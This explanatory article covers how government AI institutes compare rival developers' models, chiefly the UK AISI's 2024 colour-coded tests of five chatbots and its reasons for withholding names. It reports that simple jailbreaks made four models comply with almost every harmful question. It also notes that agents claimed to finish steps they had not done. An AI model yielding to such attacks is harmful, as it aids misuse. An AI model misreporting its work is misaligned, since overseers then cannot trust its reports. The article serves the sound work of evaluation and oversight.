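# How government AI institutes compare models from competing developers, and what they can publish

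## Why one company's test results cannot be set beside another's

A government AI institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models, the large systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The United Kingdom and the United States each have one, and both institutes have run cross-developer comparisons, in which they run the same tests under the same conditions on models from two or more competing companies. The companies also test their own models and publish much of what they find. But each company uses its own methods, so a reader comparing two companies' reports can rarely tell which model is more capable or better protected.

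### The two institutes

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Ministers gave the institute three jobs: to evaluate advanced systems, to research safety, and to pass information between governments, companies and the public (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report* (2024), and kept the abbreviation AISI. In July 2026 it moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, in a reshuffle described in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. It reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding a year. Its director, Adam Beaumont, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025)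 that it had tested more than 30 advanced models.

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* dates it to November 2023 and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* to 2024, probably because it was announced before it opened. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. NIST's web page on its duties now has the title *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, probably because of an order in which President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence", announced on 29 September in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI is still the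 handier name, and it is the one on the institute's earlier assessments. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, the institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

Neither institute can order a company to hold back a model. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that AISI was "not a regulator", would not be responsible for release decisions and would not designate any system as safe. NIST's list of CAISI's duties includes voluntary agreements and evaluations but no power over releases. On 30 November 2026, the British government was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

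A pre-deployment test, conducted before a model's public release, happens only when the developer grants access. Several developers have done so. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed at Bletchley to collaborate on safety evaluations. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the American arrangements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Beaumont thinks developers keep coming back because AISI's tests are rigorous and reproducible, though as its director he has an interest in that explanation.

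### Five choices that each company makes alone

A test score looks like a property of the model. It depends just as much on decisions made by whoever ran the test.

Companies may test their models' hacking ability in different ways. One may use capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises that the model solves by finding a hidden piece of text. Another may use a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model attempts a long, multi-step attack. A model can do well on the short exercises and fail at the long attack, so two "cyber scores" may not measure the same skill. Even if both companies use capture-the-flag tasks, one set may be harder than the other, and 40% on a hard set may be a stronger result than 60% on an easy one.

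Test results also depend on the software around the model. A model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps, for instance by running a command, reading the error message and trying again. The tester also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). A model with a budget of 200,000 tokens will fail a task that takes 500,000, however skilled it is. Choosing a good scaffold and a generous budget is part of elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation produces a low score, which someone reading the report cannot tell apart from the score of a weak model. In the tests of 2025 and 2026, testers studied the size of these effects in its own right.

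Test results also depend on when the test was run. A developer may test a checkpoint, one saved version of the model, and then continue training, so the public gets a slightly different model. Older tests can be less reliable, because once a task's solution has appeared online, a model trained on that page can answer from memory.

Last, each company sets its own danger threshold, the level of ability at which it promises to add protections, and judges its own model against it. Two companies can both announce that their models fall below their thresholds even though one model is far more dangerous, because its developer set a far higher threshold.

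The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cited this problem as a reason for founding AISI. It wrote that developers' own safety research had "no common standard in quality or consistency" and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify companies' internal evaluations. The department was justifying a new institute, but its point about standards holds even if every company tests honestly, because the tests themselves differ.

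A company can test its rivals' models once they are on sale, and launch announcements often include tables of such results. This works badly for dangerous skills, because the version on sale refuses many of the requests a tester would have to make. A low score may therefore reflect the refusals rather than a lack of skill. According to NIST, developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. A company seems unlikely to give such a version to a competitor, and according to the British founding paper, competition law and sensitivities over intellectual property already limit what firms share with each other.

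Outside auditors alone do not make companies' results comparable either. The American companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 are each to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor who works for one company can check that company's claims, but to compare companies, the auditors would have to agree on the same tests, and the milestones in the CNA report include no such step.

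With cars, by contrast, the US road-safety agency runs crash tests with dummies and shares the data with the public, as ABC News noted in its story on CAISI. If each manufacturer designed its own crash test, people would learn little about which car is safer.

### An invented example

Scores from companies' own tests can mislead readers about which model is better at hacking. In a hypothetical example, Company A reports that its new model solved 40% of the tasks in its own cyber test, and Company B reports 60% on its own test. A third party then gives both models the same 100 tasks, with the same scaffold and token budget, and A's model solves 55 while B's solves 45.

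The ranking has reversed, although neither company lied about its results. A may have chosen harder tasks, or B may have spent more effort on its scaffold. The common test does not show which explanation is right, but the models can be compared without knowing, because differences between the companies' own tests no longer affect the result.

The ten-point gap overstates how sure the third party can be that A's model is stronger. Only the tasks that one model solved and the other did not give any information about which is better. Suppose both models solved 25 of the same tasks, A's model alone solved 30, and B's alone solved 20. If the models were equally good, and each was equally likely to be the one that solved any of the 50 tasks that only one model solved, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five. Now suppose both solved 43 of the same tasks, A's model alone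 solved 12, and B's alone solved 2. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in eighty times. The headline scores are 55 and 45 in both cases. A tester can distinguish the two cases by giving the models identical tasks and recording the result of each one, but separate reports from A and B can never supply that record.

### Four findings that need several companies' models

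Giving every developer's model the same test shows the gap between the best and the worst. If one model withstands an attack that defeats all the others, a defence exists, and the other developers have less excuse for lacking it. A developer that tests only its own model cannot know whether a poor result is the best anyone can currently do or means that it has fallen behind its competitors.

Sometimes models' results barely differ because every model fails, and tests of safeguards are the clearest example. Testers look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a whole range of requests its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak for one model may not work on another. If testers find one in only one company's model, that company has a flaw to fix, but if they find one in every model they try, the more likely cause is a weakness in methods that all the companies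 use, and a government would respond to that quite differently. A company can't tell from its own results whether every other company's model fails too.

Comparing models over time shows how fast the frontier advances. The frontier is the best score that any company's model has reached at each date, and because the lead can pass from one company to another, one company's results are not enough to track it. The same data show how far other models lag behind. For example, if the leading model first solved half of a test in January and a rival's model did so in July, the lag on that test would be six months. On its home page, the AI Security Institute (AISI) features a study of "how far behind the frontier" open-weight models are, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall such a model once people have copies of it, so if an ability is safe only while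 a few companies control it, the lag is roughly the time left to prepare. CAISI also has an interest in the lag, because its duties include assessing foreign systems and the state of international competition.

A common test also gives a reference point for a single new score. Suppose a model due for release next week solves 45 tasks out of 100. The tester runs a reference model, one already on the market, through the same tasks. If the older model solves 44, the release adds little to what the public can already do, but if it solves 10, the release is a large step. A developer can make this comparison with its own previous model, which shows how far the company has come but not whether a rival has been selling the same ability for months. For a government weighing the extra danger of one more release, the comparison with the rival's model often matters more.

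### Misuse and the weakest model

Someone who wants help with a crime can try another chatbot if the first one refuses, which changes what counts as a good result for the industry.

Suppose, in another invented case, that five companies' models face the same 100 dangerous requests. Four of them refuse 95 and the fifth refuses 20. The average is 80 refusals, but a person who knows about the fifth model can use it to get answers to 80 of the requests. If the four careful companies raise their refusals from 95 to 99, the average rises to about 83, but this person can still get the same 80 answers unless the fifth model improves.

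Even when no model is weak, someone who tries a request on several models can be more likely to get an answer. Suppose each of the five models refuses 95 out of 100 requests. If their lapses are unrelated, someone who puts one request to all five has about a 23% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95⁵). If all five lapse on the same five requests, the chance stays at 5%, but every model answers those five. A tester can tell which is the case only by putting the same requests to every model.

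The argument has limits. A model that refuses nothing but knows little about the subject is not much help to a criminal, so the most worrying model is the least protected of those capable enough to help. Testers therefore have to measure ability and protection together, across companies. Switching to the weak model also takes effort and perhaps money, because the person has to find it and get access. The average, weighted by how many people use each model, is still the right figure for other questions, such as how often an ordinary user runs into a harmful answer.

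How much readers can learn about individual models depends largely on how an institute publishes its results. A pooled result merges many models' scores into one trend or average, so readers can't see that the fifth model is weak from the average of 80. An anonymised result gives each model's score separately but replaces its name with a label, as AISI did with colours in 2024. Readers can see that one of the five is badly protected, but not which one.

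## April to May 2024: the UK institute tests five models under colour names

In April 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), now the AI Security Institute, ran one set of tests on five publicly available large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. It published the results on 20 May, the day before an international AI summit opened in Seoul, in its first technical blog post, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. AISI identified the models only as coming from "major labs" and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, without explaining the labels.

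In a progress report the same day, the AI Security Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that the institute had already examined one frontier model before its release. He called the April exercise a baseline. The tests ran on Inspect, the institute's own testing software, which it had opened to everyone on 10 May, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024). Other testers could use the same software, but not the institute's private questions.

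The tests covered hacking, chemistry and biology, work as an agent (a model that takes a series of actions by itself), and resistance to harmful requests.

### Hacking exercises

AISI measured hacking skill with 105 capture-the-flag tasks. Eighty-three came from picoCTF, a Carnegie Mellon University competition designed for high-school students, and 12 came from a university-level competition at New York University. Experts wrote the other 10 for the institute, which kept them private. The models worked in a scaffold with a Python interpreter, a command line and tools for editing files. For the harder tasks, the testers used another scaffold that also had the specialist software human contestants use.

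Each model had three attempts at a task, and one success counted as solving it, which raises the scores. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on any one attempt has about a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three (1 − 0.7³). The same rule applied to every model, so the comparison is fair, but a score of 60% does not mean that a model succeeds on 60% of its attempts.

The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school tasks. On the university tasks, they sometimes reverse engineered a file (worked out what a program does without its source code) but made no progress on the other kinds of problem. Cryptography was the hardest subject overall. There were only 12 university tasks, so one extra success raises a model's score by more than eight percentage points, and small differences between models at that level mean little.

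AISI used the private tasks to check for leaked answers. If the models had been repeating solutions from their training data, they should have done much worse on unpublished tasks. They did about as well on these as on the published ones, and AISI concluded that leaks were unlikely to explain the results.

The check can catch a large leak but could miss a moderate one. Suppose a model's real success rate is 40% and leaked solutions have raised its public score to 60%. About one time in six, it would solve at least six of 10 private tasks, matching or beating its public score. The check also assumes that the private tasks were about as hard as the public ones. AISI warned that the public tasks were educational exercises and might not cover the kinds of hacking that matter most for security.

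### Science questions and the automated grader

For chemistry and biology, AISI used more than 600 private questions in four areas: basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and the automation of biology with lab robots or remote laboratories. Experts wrote the questions, some as a novice would ask them and some as a specialist would. The novice questions often contained a misconception that the model had to notice. Models answered in their own words, so they could not pick a correct option by luck.

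For comparison, human experts with PhDs or relevant work experience answered the same kinds of question. They could search the web and took up to an hour on each answer. Two experts covered basic biology, three covered chemistry, three covered automation, and 11 covered advanced biology, where each answered only some of the questions. A claim that a model equals "PhD-level experts" therefore rests on a small number of people in each area.

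Red, Purple and Blue performed about as well as the experts overall. Yellow gave incomplete or partly complete answers more often than the other models and the experts, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Green did marginally worse than the experts, but the evidence for this is much weaker (p < 0.05, or less than one chance in 20). Even if none of the five models differed from the experts, five comparisons could produce at least one result that strong up to 23% of the time.

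Performance varied by topic in ways the averages did not show. Purple beat the experts on advanced biology questions that needed new ideas, because it combined specialised knowledge with creative suggestions for experiments. On questions that required code to control lab robots, models sometimes used functions that did not exist.

A model could match the experts and still get many questions wrong. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, PhD-level experts scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions, and the best models had by then outscored them by up to 60%.

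AISI asked each of the five models 600 questions five times, which produced about 15,000 answers, too many for experts to mark by hand. It used another language model to grade the answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. It adjusted the grader until its marks came closer to those of human experts, and then tested it on answers it had not used for the adjustment.

AISI measured the remaining disagreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic for how far two graders agree beyond chance. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of answers on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.52 between the automated grader and the humans, and 0.8 between one human and another. If graders would agree on 40% of answers by chance (an invented figure), those values would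 mean the automated grader matched a human on about 71% of answers and two humans matched on 88%.

The grader and the humans disagreed mostly about what counts as a partial answer. The grader marked an answer correct when humans had marked it incorrect in less than 1% of cases. This gives some confidence in the headline claim, since the grader was not inflating scores by accepting plainly wrong answers. The finding about Yellow is less certain, because Yellow stood out for its high share of partial and incomplete answers, and the grader was least reliable on those marks. If Yellow wrote shorter answers than the other models and the grader marked short answers too harshly, Yellow would look worse than it was. The finding's small p-value does not cover this risk, because it accounts for chance in the sample but not for bias in the marking.

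The testers improved the grader after the exercise, so later scores are not quite comparable with those from April 2024.

### Agent tasks

The agent tests were mostly software work, such as repairing a fault on a Linux computer or building a web application. AISI sorted tasks by how long a human expert would need. Short tasks took under an hour, and long ones could take more than four hours and up to 20. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do, supplied tasks of both kinds. Some of the short tasks came from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants, and AISI added one task of its own to each group. Agents had a budget of 300,000 tokens for a short task and 10 million for a long one.

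Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks, and Green completed less than 10%. These figures are averages over ten runs of each version of a task. This is a stricter rule than the best of three runs used for hacking, so agent scores cannot be compared directly with hacking scores. On short tasks the models often made small mistakes, such as syntax errors in their code.

No model finished a long task, although some reached early milestones. The models drew up good plans but then tested their work too little or failed to correct an early mistake, and they sometimes reported finishing steps they had not. The testers ran each version of a long task five times. A model that could complete a task one time in ten would fail all five runs 59% of the time, so a model with no successes on a task might still be able to complete it occasionally. The exercise gives no result for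 tasks of between one and four hours, which fell between the two groups.

A weak scaffold could have made all the models look incapable, so AISI tested its scaffold on GAIA, a benchmark on which other teams had published scores. It scored 25%, just ahead of a scaffold called FRIDAY at 24% and behind the leader, from the AutoGen team, at 32%. Hogarth said in AISI's progress report that this put it firmly in the benchmark's top three.

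The GAIA check makes it unlikely that the tools were simply poor, but it does not show whether they suited every model equally. A GAIA score depends on both the scaffold and the model inside it, and AISI gave only one figure. Green's low result might partly come from a poor fit with software that happened to work well for Purple. The gap of at least ten points between them is probably too wide for that to be the whole explanation, but only a test with a second scaffold could have settled the question. GAIA also supplied some of the short tasks in the test itself, and it offers little evidence about how the scaffold performs on tasks of 10 or 20 hours.

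### Harmful requests

The last group of tests measured safeguards, the training that makes a model refuse dangerous or illegal requests. AISI used two sets of harmful questions, one from the public benchmark HarmBench and one it had written privately about abilities of particular concern. It asked Red, Purple, Blue and Green the questions, first directly and then with simple attacks meant to get around the refusals.

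Most of the models seldom complied when asked directly, but Green complied with up to 28% of the private questions. A user would have needed no skill to get those answers. Private questions are useful because a developer can train its model to refuse the exact questions in a public benchmark, and the model may then look safer on that benchmark than it is on similar new questions.

With the attacks, all four models complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question in both sets. Counting the most compliant of five answers makes sense because someone with bad intentions can also ask five times.

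A model that complies but gives wrong answers is less dangerous, so the testers also checked whether the attack reduced accuracy. The harmful questions had no correct answers that they could report, so they used harmless questions on similar subjects and compared each model's answers with and without the attack. Accuracy did not fall substantially. Applying this result to the harmful questions is an inference, though a reasonable one when the subjects are so close.

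These results support a claim about the four models as a group, but hardly any claim about how they rank. AISI developed a separate attack for each model, so a difference in scores could have come from the quality of the attack. The scores were also so close to the maximum that there was little left to rank, and the exercise could not show whether one model had taken ten minutes to break and another ten days. Because the attacks were separate, the results do not show that one universal jailbreak works on every company's model, only that the testers found a simple attack that worked on each.

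The failure the five models shared persisted in later testing. By late 2025, AISI had found weaknesses in every system it had tested, according to the AISI trends report. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported major gaps in every leading model the institute had examined, naming Claude and Gemini.

### Gaps in the comparison

Only the hacking and science tests covered all five models. The results that AISI described in words for each colour were these:

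| Model | Science questions | Agent tasks | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | About level with experts | No result | Gave way to simple attacks |
| Purple | About level with experts, ahead on some topics | 20–40% of short tasks, no long ones | Gave way to simple attacks |
| Blue | About level with experts | 20–40% of short tasks, no long ones | Gave way to simple attacks |
| Green | Marginally weaker than experts | Under 10% of short tasks, long tasks unclear | Complied with up to 28% of private questions unprompted by any attack, and gave way to simple attacks |
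| Yellow | More incomplete answers | No result | No result |

The table leaves out the hacking results because AISI broke them down by the models' colour names only in a chart, and didn't name any colours when it discussed them.

AISI listed Green among the models that took both short and long tasks, but two sentences later wrote that Green had not taken the long ones. Its summary that "no current models" could manage long tasks is therefore based on two or three models.

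AISI said it had concentrated on the most capable models for some problems, which is probably why Red and Yellow were missing from the agent tests. It did not explain why Yellow had no safeguard result. This gap matters because the institute's headline was that "all tested" models were highly vulnerable, and a reader could easily take "all" to mean all five.

### What readers could and could not learn

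Each model kept its colour throughout, so readers could follow it from one test to the next, which pooled results would have prevented. The best example is Green, which had the weakest safeguards against direct requests and came close to the experts on science questions. Its weak refusals were therefore a real concern in chemistry and biology, even though it had the lowest agent score of the three reported and a poor agent is of limited use to a criminal.

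The gap between models also depended on the skill. In science, three models were about level with the experts and the other two were not far behind. In agent work, Purple and Blue completed at least twice as many short tasks as Green. An estimate of the state of AI that spring based on one model's agent score could have been far too high or too low.

Names would have added less to the finding on safeguards, because all four models tested failed, which points to a shared weakness whoever made them. The anonymity still made this result slightly harder to interpret, because AISI did not say how many companies had made the five models. It referred to "labs", so there were at least two, but two of the models could have come from the same developer.

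Because the models were identified only by colour, readers could not act on the differences between them. A hospital choosing a chatbot could not avoid Green, and a journalist could not ask Green's developer why its model answered questions that the others refused. Nobody could check a company's public claims about safety against its model's results. Other researchers could not repeat the tests on the same models, which is the usual way to catch measurement errors. When the developers released new versions, the public could not tell whether Green's successor had improved.

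AISI gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model, so a company could presumably work out its own colour and compare its results with those of four unnamed competitors. That gives developers an incentive to improve, but outsiders can't check whether any of them responded.

Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* pointed out that the public did not know whether the institute had been given the latest versions of the models. It quoted the BBC's technology editor, Zoe Kleinman, who doubted that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra. She was probably right, because the tests took place in April and both companies presented those systems in mid-May.

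### How the press read the results

The government announced the results alongside the institute's plan to open an office in San Francisco, and many outlets focused on the office. NBC Boston's *Britain expands AI Safety Institute to San Francisco*, a CNBC report, covered the findings well down the page, noted that the government had not named the models, and gave as much attention to criticism that Britain had no formal AI regulation. Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* repeated the official claim that no government-backed body had published such evaluations before. *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office* (Landi, 2024) quoted Hogarth's more modest claim that the institute could now share "some details" of its work with the public for the first time.

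Outlets that led with the tests focused mostly on the safeguards, but they reported different figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported that the models complied in 90% to 100% of cases over five attempts, while Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* gave 98% to 100%. AISI's text gave no figure, only "almost every question", so the two outlets probably read the same chart differently. Both correctly reported results for four models. Cybersecurity Dive called the safeguards in all five "ineffective". Hale, in *AI guardrails can be easily beaten, even if you don't mean to*, also wrote of five and confused the blog post with an interim international report on AI safety published days earlier.

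Infosecurity Magazine also concluded from the hacking tasks that language models were probably not much help to attackers. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because the tasks were student exercises, which are weak evidence of how well a model could do smaller jobs for an attacker, such as writing a convincing email. Such conclusions also become outdated quickly. In AISI's later report, the success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025.

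Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that AISI had declined to say which companies' models it had tested. It presented the results alongside a critique that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had published three days earlier. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that laboratory tests cannot establish whether a product is safe in use, and that a body which needs companies' permission to test, and cannot block a release, has little power over them. AISI largely accepted the first objection, writing that its work gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe". The second objection applies less to this exercise than to tests before release, because these models were already available to the public.

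Several reporters named companies anyway. Villegas (2024), in *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds*, followed the findings with safety statements from OpenAI, Meta and Google, and Hale contrasted the results with the same three companies' claims. Neither reporter could know whether any of the three had a model among the five. A company whose model had done comparatively well, or had not been tested, had no published result to cite in its defence.

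## Why the 2024 results carried no company names

AISI set out its rules on publication in a February 2024 paper on its approach to evaluations, three months before it released the colour-coded results. It aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results and would restrict proprietary, sensitive or national-security information (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. It called its work a "secondary check" and repeated that it was not a regulator.

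These rules allowed AISI to withhold company names, but they don't establish why it did. Keeping methods confidential protects test questions and attack techniques, and naming the company beside a score would reveal neither. All five models were already in public use, so AISI had no unreleased product to keep secret. AISI did not define "sensitive", which could cover almost anything. In the May results, AISI wrote that it had anonymised the models and given each developer detailed findings on its own model. It gave no reason for using colours instead of names, so any explanation is an inference.

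AISI left out model names even before it used colours. Its February paper described several earlier experiments without naming any of the models. In one, language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In another, AISI asked a model for career advice for an invented teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were not. That result would be no use to an attacker, so a fear of helping attackers can't fully explain why AISI left out names.

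### Access that companies could withdraw

The most likely explanation is that AISI needed the companies' goodwill. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology founded the institute, it wrote that the institute's research and evaluations would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". No law gave AISI that access, so a company that came last in a published ranking could have refused to hand over its next model.

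The companies' promises were vague. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). The agreement at Bletchley Park that November was also vague. The chair's statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), sets no deadline for access, no minimum testing period and no rule on which version a company must supply. Governments planned to share test outcomes with other countries where a model would be deployed, but the statement does not mention publishing them.

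The Bletchley statement also gave Britain a weak claim to test American models. It described governments' role mainly as ensuring external testing of models "developed within their countries", and most of the leading developers were American. Britain could point only to a clause preserving the right of countries where a model is deployed to protect their citizens.

Ministers chose this arrangement partly for speed. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023) that the next models would arrive within six months, while a law took about a year to pass. She presented the companies' voluntary agreement as evidence that they wanted outside scrutiny.

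In April 2024, as AISI was testing the five models, Politico reported that the agreement was not working. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the story in its newsletter. Only Google DeepMind had shared models with AISI before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving AISI time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. Others at the companies worried about intellectual property leaks and launch delays.

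The report may not have been accurate in every detail. Some readers of the newsletter pointed out that nobody had published the text of a commitment, and one suspected that it was no more than the Bletchley statement. AISI's own February progress report is also hard to reconcile with the story. According to techUK's *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, AISI had begun pre-deployment testing "for companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind". Anthropic might have shared a different model, or the sentence might only have listed companies that had agreed to testing in principle.

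Hogarth wrote in the progress report published with the test results on 20 May that AISI had seen "real engagement" from leading companies on pre-deployment testing and would say more in due course. He did not name the companies or respond to the claim that three had held back. The report's account is still on the AI Security Institute's website.

MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the reported access problems "if accurate, a major concern" in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 28 May 2024. They thought tests of models already on sale were worthwhile but no substitute for the promised tests before release. The committee asked the government to list the models it had tested before release, summarise the findings, and say whether any developer had refused to make changes. Computer Weekly reported that it also wanted the government to name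 any developer that had refused access.

The government, by then Labour, replied on 10 January 2025, according to the date on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025). It was still working on access agreements with developers, according to the law firm Wiggin. It planned a law to put AISI on a statutory footing, but the aim was to strengthen its leadership of "voluntary collaboration". In October 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan still described AISI's testing as voluntary, according to a copy of his written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported only in August 2026 that ministers were not ruling out compulsory tests.

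The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the voluntary system affected the tests themselves as well as access. Its *Safety first?* described the voluntary agreements as "fraying" and, as Computer Weekly noted, reported that many evaluators thought current tests suited companies better than they suited the public or regulators. Inside the companies, commercial incentives favoured tests of performance and of problems that could embarrass the firm. The institute proposed a legal power to approve models before they go on the market.

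The same argument could apply to publication, since an institute that needs permission to test has a reason not to publish results that would make companies refuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism was about access and test design, so linking it to the colour names is an inference.

AISI's dependence on the companies for access only partly explains the missing names. AISI didn't need special access for the April exercise, at least for the safeguard tests, because it limited its attacks to standard queries that any paying customer could send. A company could still have retaliated by withholding its next model. Later in 2024, when access was still voluntary, AISI and its American counterpart published named reports, each on a single model and with the developer's cooperation. AISI could therefore name companies while depending on them, but publishing an unwelcome ranking of rivals was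 risky.

### Share prices

A government ranking could affect the value of the companies in it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were all publicly traded in 2024, and investors were closely following their progress in AI.

The department worried about market effects in another context. When the committee took oral evidence, an MP asked whether the department would publish the outside interests of AISI's leaders. Sarah Munby, its most senior official, replied that running updates on people's shareholdings could be "market moving". Hogarth had been an investor, and she said he had agreed to sell all his holdings related to the institute's work at their value when he was appointed. Her remark was not about test results, so it is weak evidence of why those results used colours instead of company names.

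Governments normally release market-moving information to everyone at the same moment, as Britain's statistics office does with inflation figures, and AISI could have done the same. Scores on hacking exercises for high-school students would probably not have moved Google's share price much anyway. Lost sales were a more realistic risk for a company at the bottom of a ranking, and that risk might have made companies less willing to cooperate.

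### Help for attackers

Naming the model with the weakest safeguards would tell criminals which one to use. This concern has some basis, because the model labelled Green answered up to 28% of AISI's private harmful questions without any attack.

But an attacker could have identified Green in an afternoon by putting the same 20 harmful questions to each of several popular chatbots. A model that complied 28% of the time would answer about six, and one that complied 5% of the time would answer one. Publishing the names would have saved the attacker that work, but it would also have given schools and hospitals that would never run such a test information they could not easily get themselves.

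Names would have been even less useful to an attacker who knew the simple techniques AISI used, because those techniques worked on all four models tested. Academic researchers had also already published success rates for attacks on named models. In February 2024, the paper that introduced the HarmBench questions reported these rates for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Security researchers commonly compromise by telling the manufacturer about a flaw privately, giving it a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix the flaw, and then publishing. AISI privately gave each developer its own findings, and it could have named the models a few months later. This approach works less well for jailbreaks than for ordinary software bugs, because developers still had no complete fix in late 2025. Waiting for one might have delayed publication for years.

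### An immature science

AISI acknowledged the limits of its methods. It wrote in February that AI testing had "virtually no established standards of best practice" and that it did not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback to developers. In May it was still setting up an outside panel to review its future publications. Computer Weekly quoted Hogarth describing AI safety as "a very young and emerging field".

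A ranking based on such tests could be unfair. Suppose five equally skilled models each have a 50% chance of solving any one of 100 tasks, and their results are independent. The best and worst would still score about 12 points apart on average. (Each score has a standard deviation of five points, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest of five such scores is about 2.3 standard deviations.) On AISI's university-level hacking test, which had 12 tasks, the average gap would be about four tasks. If AISI had published names, the lowest-ranked company might have lost customers because of chance.

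The immaturity of the science seems a good reason for caution, especially about the safeguard tests, in which AISI used a different attack on each model. But testers can print margins of error next to names. AISI also thought the science was good enough to support saying that several models matched PhD-level experts, a claim newspapers were sure to repeat. Immaturity is a better reason not to rank the models than not to name them, and AISI could have named all five without ranking them.

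### Contracts and freedom of information

AISI may have signed contracts that prevented it from naming the models, but if so, it had not published them. In January 2025 the government said it was still securing access agreements, which suggests that few were in place in spring 2024. There is also no obvious reason for a confidentiality agreement covering an unreleased model to cover a released one.

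Some terms of service restrict what ordinary customers can publish about test results. Oracle, a database company, has long forbidden customers to publish performance comparisons without its permission. Amazon and Google have allowed customers of their cloud services to publish such tests only if they include the information needed to repeat them. AISI could not easily have met that condition because it kept many of its questions private. But it's unclear whether AISI used any model under such terms, and leaving out the names would have hidden a breach without preventing it. Many researchers published named scores for commercial chatbots at the time.

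Britain's Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to request records held by government departments, and AISI was part of one. A department can refuse a request if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or national security. These exemptions could have helped AISI refuse a request for the names, but they can't explain why it left the names out of its results, because they don't forbid a department to publish. A separate exemption for information that someone else supplied in confidence would be hard to apply to scores that AISI had produced itself.

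### What the labels cost

The government had promised something more open. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations", and the participants at Bletchley named public trust in AI safety as their shared objective. In its press release on the testing plan, the UK Government welcomed a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging the safety of their models. With the names removed, the public had to trust AISI's results without being able to check them, much as it had previously had to trust the companies' own.

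Buyers could not use the results to avoid Green. Developers with better safeguards also gained less from the money they had spent on making their models refuse dangerous requests, because they had no government result to show customers.

Outside researchers had nearly everything they needed to repeat the public parts of the exercise except the models' names. They could download AISI's testing software, the high-school hacking tasks, HarmBench and many of the short agent tasks. If they had known which model Green was, they could have run it in a second scaffold to check its low agent score.

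Withholding the names became a greater loss over time because companies update their models and withdraw old ones from sale, so nobody may be able to run the April 2024 versions again. If AISI had named the models, its scores would have been a public baseline for each company's later models.

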